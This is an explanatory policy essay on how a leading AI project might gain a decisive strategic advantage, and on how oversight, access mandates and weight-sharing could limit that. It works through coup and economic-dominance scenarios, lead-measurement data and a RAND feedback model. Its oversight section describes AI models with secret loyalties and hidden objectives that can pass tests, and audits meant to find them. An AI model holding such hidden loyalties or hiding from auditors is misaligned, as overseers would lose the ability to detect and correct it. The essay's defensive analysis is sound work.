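# Limiting a leading AI project's advantage through external oversight, low-cost access and shared weights

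## How a leading AI project could gain a decisive advantage

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers worry that one AI project, run by either a company or a state, could get so far ahead that no rival or government could check it. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and resources large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Proposed safeguards include outside oversight of the leading project (the leader), a legal duty to sell others cheap access to its best models, and a duty to give rivals the models themselves. How much any of these would help depends on how the leader would turn its lead into dominance, which could happen in more than one way.

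### What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines an actor as having one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Tom Davidson quotes this definition in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy. Davidson works there and has contributed much of the recent argument on the subject.

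A project that meets this definition might be too cautious or too scrupulous to use its advantage. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

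Wealth alone does not give a project a decisive advantage. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. He also calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive. Similarly, influence is not enough, because a firm that gets its way by lobbying still depends on officials who could tax it, break it up or nationalise it.

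Being first is not enough either. For a few years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and one participant in Grace's discussion thought it could have dominated the world by using them on Soviet cities at once. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. With AI, the main worry is often a small group rather than a whole country, and Grace added that a small group inside the bomb project would have had a hard time dominating the world even if the country could have done it.

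### How a model turns into power

Current AI models consist of weights, the learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. A developer can retain that control by keeping the weights private and selling access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send requests over a network to the developer's computers, which run the model and return only its answers. The developer sets the price and can cut a customer off. However, a rival can train its own model on those answers to copy the original's abilities, which is called distillation.

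Developers also use their models themselves, and this internal deployment can begin long before any sale. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a head start of months as normal practice at the time. The number of copies a developer can run at once depends on its inference compute, the computing capacity for running models, which is separate from the capacity used to train them. With only a few chips, a system that outperforms human experts would amount to one very good adviser. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, provided that each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

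### A lead of months becomes a gap in capability

The best-known route to a decisive advantage starts with automating AI research. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimated that perhaps a thousand top experts drive progress in AI algorithms today, and that AI systems able to match them would raise the number to millions. Those systems would design better systems, which would do the next round of research faster. This rapid acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI doing AI research, is called an intelligence explosion.

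Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A automates its research. The lead stays at three months on the calendar, but if A's research now runs at, say, ten times the old pace, A makes two and a half years of progress by the old standard in that time. B, whose researchers are still people, then faces a competitor that is years ahead. B will automate three months after A and follow the same curve, but until then A has a window in which it could gain a decisive advantage.

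While the window is open, the leader has reasons to keep its best models to itself. Forethought expects developers to withhold the most powerful abilities, such as hacking and weapons research, from the public on safety grounds, and to release less dangerous ones after a delay. A model held back for six months is ordinarily somewhat better than what the public has, but in an explosion it could be vastly more capable.

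The leader can also use its time ahead to extend its lead. It can buy up chips with the money that its superior demonstrations attract, sabotage competitors, or lobby for rules that burden them. Rising costs also favor the leader. Davidson said in an interview that spending on AI development was roughly tripling every year, while the world's annual output of computer chips was worth less than a trillion dollars, so a trillion-dollar project would leave no room for a second one. A government could also order its country's projects to merge into one, which Forethought thinks could create a lead of many years.

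How wide the gap would become is disputed. Much depends on whether a million automated researchers, sharing the chips that a thousand people used before, would make progress far faster or would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Even with a wide gap, the leader could dominate others only by turning its better models into control of a state, an army or an economy.

### A small group seizes a state

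Coups have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and the reluctance of either group can stop an attempt. Forethought's report on coups describes three ways advanced AI could remove that check. Armies and governments might replace people with AI systems openly loyal to one leader. Developers might build systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally until the person who secretly controls them activates them. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. This third danger depends most on how far ahead the leading project is, because systems with open or secret loyalties are dangerous only once other institutions have chosen to rely on them, while exclusive access requires no such choice by outsiders.

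Exclusive access requires power to concentrate within the leading project as well as between projects. Employees can currently use versions of new models with few restrictions. As models grow more dangerous, the project has good reason to limit who may use them, but the limits may not bind the people at the top. A chief executive can demand unrestricted, unmonitored use on grounds of productivity, and a head of state can do so on grounds of national security. AI systems then replace the research staff who might have noticed how the models were being used. Davidson describes a scenario in which a few executives or officials divert 1% of the project's computing capacity to working out how they could best seize power. Millions of copies work on the problem and complete a month's research every day. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required developers to publicly disclose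 the capabilities of models they deployed internally.

If the armed forces already relied on autonomous weapons, superior hacking might then let the group disable some and take over others. It would not need to control them all, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. If the armed forces had not automated, the group might secretly design and build weapons in factories without human workers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company has raised trillions of dollars and built an industrial base run by robots. When the government moves to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of small drones. A head of state with exclusive access to the AI could move more slowly, using it for propaganda, legal manoeuvres and election strategy until no court or legislature could stop them.

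Control of one country is not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but it could become one if that country also led the world in AI by a wide margin. The leading projects are in such countries: the United States for now, in Forethought's judgement, and possibly China later.

The case for this route rests on historical analogy and invented scenarios, and it assumes AI well beyond anything that existed when Forethought made the case. Davidson expects people to take one convenient step after another towards more control, and does not believe that anybody is plotting a coup. This makes him hopeful, because safeguards already in place might keep most people from ever being tempted. He also grants that the danger from exclusive access disappears if many parties have AI of similar strength, though an army of robots loyal to a president would still be dangerous however many AI companies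 there were.

### The leader outgrows everyone else

A leader might also win without force, by coming to produce more than the rest of the world combined. In his Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson described how a company could attempt this. About half of world output goes to human workers as wages, and he estimates that pay for cognitive work makes up at least 30% of output and possibly as much as 50%. If one company came out of an intelligence explosion with the only highly advanced AI and outbid everyone for chips, humans would supply a negligible share of the world's cognitive work, and the money that used to pay them for it would go to the company.

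With no comparable competitor to undercut it, the company can charge monopoly prices, well above cost. Davidson imagines it taking 90% of the value that its systems add to a customer's business. Customers would accept because the remaining 10% would still be worth more to them than any other offer.

Even at the top of Davidson's range, this income would give the company only about half of world output, and it would depend on other people's factories, land and raw materials. So the company would spend the income on physical capital, buying machinery and materials, designing its own robots, and making deals with governments for lightly regulated zones (his examples are Texas, Siberia and Canada).

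In Forethought's essay on growth, Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Even spending a trillion dollars a year, the company could not buy nearly that much, so it would have to use its robots and factories to make more robots and factories. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to exceed $400 trillion, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AI reaches human level, which would bring the company to roughly $1.7 trillion in nine months.

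He therefore thought it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. In a later addition he raised the odds somewhat, because he thought the right comparison was with AI at the end of an intelligence explosion, which might build self-copying industry much faster. He also argued that a government would have strong security reasons to step in against a company that was amassing the industrial basis of an army, and he called it "a bit of a stretch" that no powerful actor would push back. He thought it more realistic that a company would get part of the way and then use its hold on industry to take political control, so the economic route may end in a coup.

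The case is stronger for a country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks that share would very likely rise above half if American companies owned the AI that replaced cognitive workers everywhere. He is less certain about physical work because China is well ahead in robots. From there, he thinks the US share could pass 90%, provided the country kept exclusive control of the technology.

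The step from half to nearly everything depends on how economies grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that once AI and robots can replace human labour, output can buy more labour, which makes more output, so the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. He models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is then k times the economy's current size, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another, and k is chosen so that the larger would reach infinity in year 100. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller by year 50, and eleven times by year 90. No real economy reaches infinity, but the argument depends only on the ratio widening.

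Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. If it did, trade would complicate his model, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. If the United States, with 25% of world output, cut itself off, it would fall behind the other 75%. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start, alone or with allies. Davidson finds this plausible because the United States and its allies already have more than half, and because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He says a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. This roughly matches an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, now one to three, since an eightfold rise in the American share itself would exceed 100%.

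No country makes everything it needs, and replacing foreign suppliers of chip-making machines, for example, would be very expensive for any country. Davidson thinks a determined leader might accept the loss, because it would be temporary and would matter little when output is doubling every year or faster.

Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Trailing countries can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single published graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Customers with API access can train their own models on the answers, and buyers of robots can take them apart. Above all, the leader's own companies would want to sell. American AI would be worth most when combined with workers and factories around the world, so American firms would compete to,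 for example, teach German workers to make new machines in German factories, which would leave the machines in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to ban its own companies from some of their most profitable business. Davidson thinks a power-seeking group might do that after a coup, or a bloc of democracies might do it to outgrow authoritarian states. He is most uncertain about how strong this diffusion would be.

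A country that did get far ahead could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If it didn't, other countries would catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover.

### Hoarding innovations without an explosion

A leading project might gain a decisive advantage even without an intelligence explosion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over even if AI develops gradually. He accepted the common expectation that AI will arrive more like the industrial revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with discoveries spreading among many firms through trade and theft. But he disagreed with the many people who conclude from this that nobody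 will pull far ahead.

He started from military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he believed that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as those thirty years, and if it runs a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should.

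A project can gain such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project works with all the public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations has the most to work with and adds to them fastest. He expected leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and live on money from investors or governments. He saw no reason why leaks should speed up as much as research; the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. In his central scenario, the leader's one-year advantage shrinks to six months midway, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the industrial revolution. His own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, and six months would be worth thirty years only with a speed-up of at least sixty times.

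However, a project that hoards its innovations gives up revenue it could spend on chips and staff, and in an economy growing this fast, a few years without that revenue might be enough to make it fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent roughly a billion dollars a year. That shows investors' patience in ordinary times, but it is weaker evidence about a boom in which rivals' incomes are multiplying. As a middle course, the leader can sell API access and keep its methods secret, though this would allow some distillation by rivals.

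Another reply is that technology spreads even when its owners try to keep it secret. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but smugglers took blueprints and expertise abroad anyway. Kokotajlo thought a single company would leak much less than a national economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 300 secret ideas in a field that produces 100 a year is three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. Leads in time therefore shrink as general progress accelerates, unless the leader produces most of its progress itself. He compared this to two identical cars that join a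 motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, they stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. But if nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both, the gap in time nearly closes.

A leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends on how much of its progress comes from inside. In a gradual takeoff with open publication and brisk trade, most of it comes from outside, so Kokotajlo's correction is a strong argument against a decisive advantage. The correction applies less to a leader whose own models do most of its research and that shares neither the models nor the results. Kokotajlo continued to think that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano, who had doubted that a company could do this, agreed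 that a major state could pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones, and that a company could capture the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" without having to fight it.

### Safeguards against each route

Outside oversight of the leading project should make it harder for a small group to seize control of a state, because people independent of the project's executives would see who uses its strongest models and for what. An access mandate would legally require the leader to sell API access on set terms. This should keep the leader from outgrowing everyone else, because a supplier that has to sell cheaply cannot keep most of the value its models add. Weight-sharing would give named rivals the leader's weights. The rivals could then run the same models on their own chips and use them for their own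 AI research, which should keep a lead of months from becoming a large gap in capability.

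## Measuring the lead and deciding when to act

All three safeguards have drawbacks, so a government considering them needs to know how far ahead the leader is and whether its lead is growing. It could measure the lead in months or in capability. It could also look at the leader's share of the world's AI chips, its unreleased models, and how much of its research is already done by AI.

### What a regulator could measure

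A lead is easiest to understand in months, but nobody knows how long a current lead will last until a rival catches up. A regulator therefore has to look backwards and find when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one now. This misses any progress the leader has made since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to an index of difficult tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, had already reached 60, but the measured lag would have been 3.4 months even if Fable had scored 80.

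A regulator can avoid this problem by comparing capability directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than fifty tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each test it fits a curve that gives the expected result at every index score, so it can compare models from different years even after the older tests have become too easy. But index points have no natural unit, and Epoch calls a score on its own "an abstract number". A lead can also vary between skills, which an average doesn't show. Models whose weights anyone can download trail by about four months on the whole index, but by about seven on a test of furniture assembly described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The skills that matter most for a decisive advantage are probably hacking, weapons research and AI research, and a project could be far ahead in one of these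 with an ordinary average score.

The leader's share of AI chips limits how many copies of its model it can run. Chips are harder to hide than a model because they sit in large buildings, but they are a poor guide to how good the model is. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Eight months after GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a third of a point of it with about a seventh of its training computation. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for, because a data centre that serves customers looks the same from outside as one that runs automated researchers, and the owner can switch between the two.

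The lead also depends on the gap between the leader's best internal model and its best released one. If scores rise 15 index points a year, roughly the recent pace, an internal model six months ahead of the released one would score 7.5 points higher. Followers hold models back too, so public scores can overstate or understate the lead. Only someone with access to internal test results can measure the gap between internal and released models, and a developer can postpone the tests.

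The extent to which AI has automated the leader's research is the measure closest to the cause of an intelligence explosion. The obvious statistic, the share of research work that AI does, is a bad guide to speed. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work only doubles the pace, while automating 80% makes it five times as fast, 90% ten times and 95% twenty times. A regulator watching the share would see it rise steadily for years with modest effects before a small further rise sped up research enormously. The regulator could instead measure the pace directly by having some teams do the same projects with and without AI, but this would be slow and expensive, and the leader would have little reason to agree to it.

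### Where the leads stood in 2026

Leads between released models have been short since 2024. Epoch AI found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest index score for 352 days. Seventeen models held first place after GPT-4 and up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

These figures understate how long companies have led, because a company's new model can replace its own earlier one in first place. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, which had been first for 96 days, so OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days, from September 2024 to March 2025. The figures can also overstate a lead, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. The best scores of six companies in Epoch's June 2026 data were as follows.

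| Company | Model | Released | Index score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 8.6 |

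The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, so this index can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic was the leader. The gap to Google also depends on when it is measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro was within a point of the best available model at its release, and it fell six points behind because other companies released new flagships before Google did. A rule based on a single day's scores would pick up a lot of this noise.

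Open-weight models show roughly how far behind a determined follower is. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed one on every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. At 15 points a year, 8 points would take just over six months. The four-month figure is probably lower because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in just 5% of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch had earlier found a lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025.

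Both estimates are probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. It also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models.

Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, now puts the top score at 174, up from 161 in June, and counts 12 times that first place passed from one company to another. Epoch recalculates past scores when it adds models and tests, so the 13-point difference isn't reliable evidence that progress has accelerated sharply. The trend line in Epoch's later analysis rises by 14 points a year from September 2024.

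### Converting months into capability

The capability gap that a lead of a given number of months represents depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At 15 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.75 points, about half the gap between open and closed models.

In the earlier example of companies A and B, the leader automated its research three months before the follower and sped up tenfold. The leader then gains 12.5 points a month on the index, while the follower gains 1.25. The gap starts at 3.75 points and grows by 11.25 a month, reaching 15 after one month, 26.25 after two and 37.5 after three, when the follower automates too. It then stays the same for as long as both keep up the new pace.

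This gap is about as large as the one between GPT-4, which scored roughly 126, and Claude Fable 5, which scored roughly 161. The whole industry took more than three years to make that much progress.

The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Distillation would shrink the gap, and so would shared discoveries, as Kokotajlo's correction of his own argument implies. With a threefold speed-up instead of a tenfold one, the gap would be 11.25 points. If the follower never automates its research, the gap keeps growing.

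Index points don't measure power. The index doesn't show how many points a project would need to defeat an army's computer security or run a factory without workers. A project 37.5 points ahead with very few chips might be less dangerous than one with a small lead and most of the world's chips. The conversion shows only that a rule stated in months could treat two very different situations as the same.

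### A model of leads that feed on themselves

The example takes the leader's speed-up as given. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's (2026) study for the American policy research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead would grow by itself. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in AI that reinforces itself until nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance within a strategically relevant time. He distinguishes this from a decisive strategic advantage, because whether a much richer country can dominate others also depends on deterrence and institutions.

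His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. It measures the gaps between them as logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The technology gap x is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap z is the difference in how much work AI does, and the hardware gap h is the difference in capacity to run it. The income gap is y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where k is the gap in other capital.

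The three AI gaps change at these rates each year:

- Technology: φ + λₓx + βz
- Deployment: ξ + ρx + λ_z z − τ(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- Hardware: ψ + μy + λ_h h

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a fixed period. Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth. It is usually negative, because knowledge leaks and followers catch up; at λₓ = −0.14, half of the technology gap disappears in about five years. A positive λₓ means better AI speeds up its own improvement, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. The other symbols describe how one gap affects another. The leader learns from using its AI (β), better AI spreads to more work (ρ), and the leader spends extra income on hardware (μ). If deployment exceeds what the hardware can support, τ slows deployment, and the leader then learns only from the AI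 it can run.

Sytsma analyses four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and whether capital adjusts quickly:

- With plentiful hardware and fast capital, everything depends on the feedback between technology and deployment.
- With plentiful hardware and slow capital, the same feedback decides whether the leader pulls away, but the income gap takes longer to open.
- With scarce hardware and fast capital, the shortage holds the leader back, unless it spends its extra income on hardware fast enough to escape.
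- With scarce hardware and slow capital, the outcome depends on whether income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce each other faster than the gaps decay.

If hardware is plentiful, the lead fades only when λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ. The forces that close the gaps must be stronger than the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. One of Sytsma's illustrations sets both λₓ and λ_z to −0.2 and both β and ρ to 0.9. Then λₓλ_z is 0.04 and βρ is 0.81, so the leader widens its lead even though its knowledge spreads to others quickly. Another sets both λₓ and λ_z to −0.25, β to 0.05 and ρ to 0.1. The products are then 0.0625 and 0.005, so the lead disappears.

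When hardware is scarce and capital is fast, the main condition becomes λₓ(λ_h + μ) > βμ. Sytsma's "stable gap" illustration sets both λs to −0.15, β to 0.2 and μ to 0.05, which satisfies the condition because 0.015 exceeds 0.010. With the same numbers but plentiful hardware, the leader would pull away, so here the shortage restrains it. If the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, the condition would fail and the shortage would protect the leader instead.

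Sytsma had good evidence for only a few of these quantities, so he ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with fast and slow capital, and followed each run for 20 years. He defined extreme dominance as a hundredfold income gap, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The table lists the figure for fast capital first.

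| Head start | Lead fades | Leader pulls away, gap under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 33.8% / 37.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 27.0% / 33.0% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 22.8% / 34.4% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 16.4% / 21.4% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether the lead faded. The stability conditions depend only on the feedbacks. The length of a lead therefore gives a regulator weak evidence about whether the lead will grow. A longer head start did, however, make the eventual gap bigger.

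These shares depend on the assumed range of λₓ and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption, and with plentiful hardware a positive λₓ always breaks the stability conditions. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an explosion, 80 got there through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the loop between technology and deployment alone. The upper limit of 0.50 is also a guess, which assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The middle column is also easy to misread, because in those runs the leader was on average only 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

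In the model, dominance could arise without an explosion, but it generally took longer. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap.

### What intervention achieved in the model

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do. He took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times richer, and changed the model's parameters from then on. One package, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on advanced chips along with restrictions on supply chains and construction. At medium strength it cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by two-fifths, and lowers λₓ by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", represents technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength it cuts β by a tenth and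 ρ by a fifth, and lowers λ_z by 0.02. The weak version of each package makes changes half as large, and the strong version makes them one and a half times as large.

The table gives the share of runs that no longer reached a hundredfold gap by year 20. The delay is the average across the runs that still reached it.

| Package | Strength | Avoided, with explosion | Delay (years) | Avoided, without explosion | Delay (years) |
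|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 | 30.1% | 2.6 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 | 92.8% | 6.9 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0.0 | 9.6% | 0.4 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 0.0 | 14.5% | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 | 19.3% | 1.3 |

A gap of less than a hundredfold can still be very large. Strong denial kept the gap below fiftyfold in 85.5% of the runs without an explosion, but in only 8.0% of those with one. The results without an explosion come from a small sample of just over 80 runs.

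Sytsma repeated the test with interventions that began at smaller and larger gaps. In runs with an explosion, strong denial that began early avoided a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time, and this share fell quickly as the follower waited. In runs without an explosion, weak and medium denial also worked better early, but strong denial worked about equally well at any of the early starting points. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. His results support this for runs with an explosion, but force mattered a lot in the other runs, where strong denial at the fivefold gap succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

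The packages did poorly against explosions partly because they were mild. Even strong denial lowered λₓ by only 0.06, and the simulation included values up to 0.50, so most explosions continued. Sytsma did not test a measure that greatly reduced the leader's ability to keep its progress to itself. Weight-sharing might do this, because the follower would receive the improvements directly.

There are other reasons for caution in applying the results to the three safeguards. The model's actors are economies, which cannot be broken up or regulated as firms can. Its interventions are made by a follower from outside, whereas an access mandate or a duty to share weights would come from a government with legal authority over the leader. The model also assumes competitive markets, so it has no monopoly pricing for an access mandate to prevent. Its timescale is years, while a company's window during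 an intelligence explosion might be months. Sytsma's advice to monitor the strength of the feedbacks and prepare responses in advance carries over best.

### When the duties should begin

A law could apply a safeguard at all times, or only once a model reaches a certain capability, the lead reaches a certain size, or AI does a certain amount of the leader's research.

A fixed capability threshold is the simplest to write, since the regulator only has to test one model. But it doesn't measure how far ahead a project is, and other developers soon reach any fixed score. Suppose a law passed in August 2025 had set the threshold at 150 index points, the score of GPT-5, then the best model. By April 2026, a duty meant for a dominant leader would have applied to Kimi K2.6, which scored 151 and whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published for anyone to download.

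A higher threshold avoids this but may trigger action too late. If lawmakers set it 20 points above the current frontier, they would have 16 months to prepare at the present pace, but about seven weeks if progress became ten times faster. The leader might also cross the threshold with an internal model that it has not yet tested.

A lead threshold is closer to the actual concern, but it can fail if the lead is measured in months. In the worked example, the leader stays three months ahead throughout, so it would never reach a six-month threshold, even as the gap grew from 3.75 points to 37.5. But OpenAI would have reached that threshold in September 2023, six months after GPT-4 came out, when nobody was close to a decisive advantage.

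A threshold in index points works better. With a limit of 10 points, the rule in the worked example would take effect about 17 days after the leader's research sped up. If the regulator needed six more weeks to collect the scores and hear the leader's objections, the gap would be about 25 points by the time it acted. A limit much lower than 10 would produce false alarms, because ordinary release schedules had already put Google six points behind in June 2026. A leader could also stay under the limit by delaying its internal tests, and a follower that wanted cheap access or free weights would have a reason to look weaker than it was.

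An automation threshold could give the earliest warning, because research speeds up before the gap opens, but it is hard to decide where to set it. If AI does half of the leader's research, the pace has at most doubled under the simple formula above, and a three-month lead is worth at most 7.5 points. Forcing the leader to hand over its weights at that stage would be premature. If the law sets the threshold at 95%, research may already be twenty times faster when the leader reaches it, and most of the window may have passed before anyone agrees on the figure. It would be better to base the threshold on the measured speed of research than on the share of work, but that would depend on records that only the leader has, and the leader also decides what counts as a research task.

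Duties that always apply cannot come too late, and they leave no threshold to argue about. But they impose their full burden even when there may be no danger. In June 2026, a permanent duty to share weights would have forced one of two nearly equal companies to give its best model to the other. This would have added a risk of theft and had little effect on anyone's chance of dominance. A permanent duty would also reduce the reward for getting ahead. If it applied only to the leader, it would pass from one company to another every few weeks. It makes more sense if it covers every project above a certain size.

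The best trigger therefore differs between the safeguards. Outside oversight should always apply to the largest projects, because the other triggers depend on the information it produces and a false alarm does little harm. An access mandate can begin at a fairly low threshold, such as a moderate lead in points or clear evidence that research has sped up, since a government can withdraw it if the lead fades. Weight-sharing needs stronger evidence because rivals cannot give back what they have learned from the weights. But the gap in the worked example grows by 11 points every month, so the legislature would have to settle the recipients, security conditions and appeals process beforehand. Officials would then only need to confirm that the trigger has been met.

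## Giving outsiders oversight of the leading project

Outside oversight would give a government the facts it needs before mandating access or weight-sharing. It would also make it harder for a few people inside the project to use its best models in secret, but it would not shrink the project's lead.

### What overseers need to see

Outsiders have mostly tested AI models shortly before public release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigates their risks, objected to this approach early on. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-release testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a model that could help a few people seize power is dangerous as soon as those people can use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation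 Apollo Research, also treats internal deployment as a key source of risk.

Overseers need access to the most capable internal model, including any version without guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). Forethought recommends that outside evaluators test such a model before the developer's own staff start using it, in case it is too dangerous to use at all.

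They also need records of who uses the model, for what, and with how much computing power. A single session may reveal little, because plotting a coup can look like lawful lobbying, and finding a flaw in a computer system is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Forethought therefore wants projects to keep logs and review them for patterns. It also wants the reviews to consider each user's job, because a biologist and a chief executive might ask the same question about military logistics for very different reasons.

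Inspectors can check these records against the allocation of computing capacity. A job uses chips whether or not anyone logs it, so they can compare the available chip-hours with the logged ones and ask about the difference. A large training run that produced no model the inspectors have seen would also stand out.

To judge how far AI has automated the leading project's research, overseers need dated test scores for successive internal models, records of how long projects take, and interviews with the researchers. They should treat the interviews with caution, since people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

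Secret loyalties are the hardest thing to find, because a model that has them may pass every test. Forethought recommends "alignment audits", which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. It cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams examined a model that had been given a hidden objective. The team that could only question the model failed to find it, while the teams that could search the training data succeeded. Forethought would give auditors the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced both, and the history of changes to that code. The experiment suggests that such access helps, but it was designed to study objectives that arise by accident, and a developer that wanted to hide a loyalty could also remove the evidence.

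### From reports to the power to stop a use

Reporting duties come first because inspectors need claims to check. Forethought wants projects to report their models' capabilities, how they use them, their safeguards against coups, and their own estimate of the risk. Projects would also disclose each model's specification, the document describing how the model should behave. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* groups similar disclosures under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

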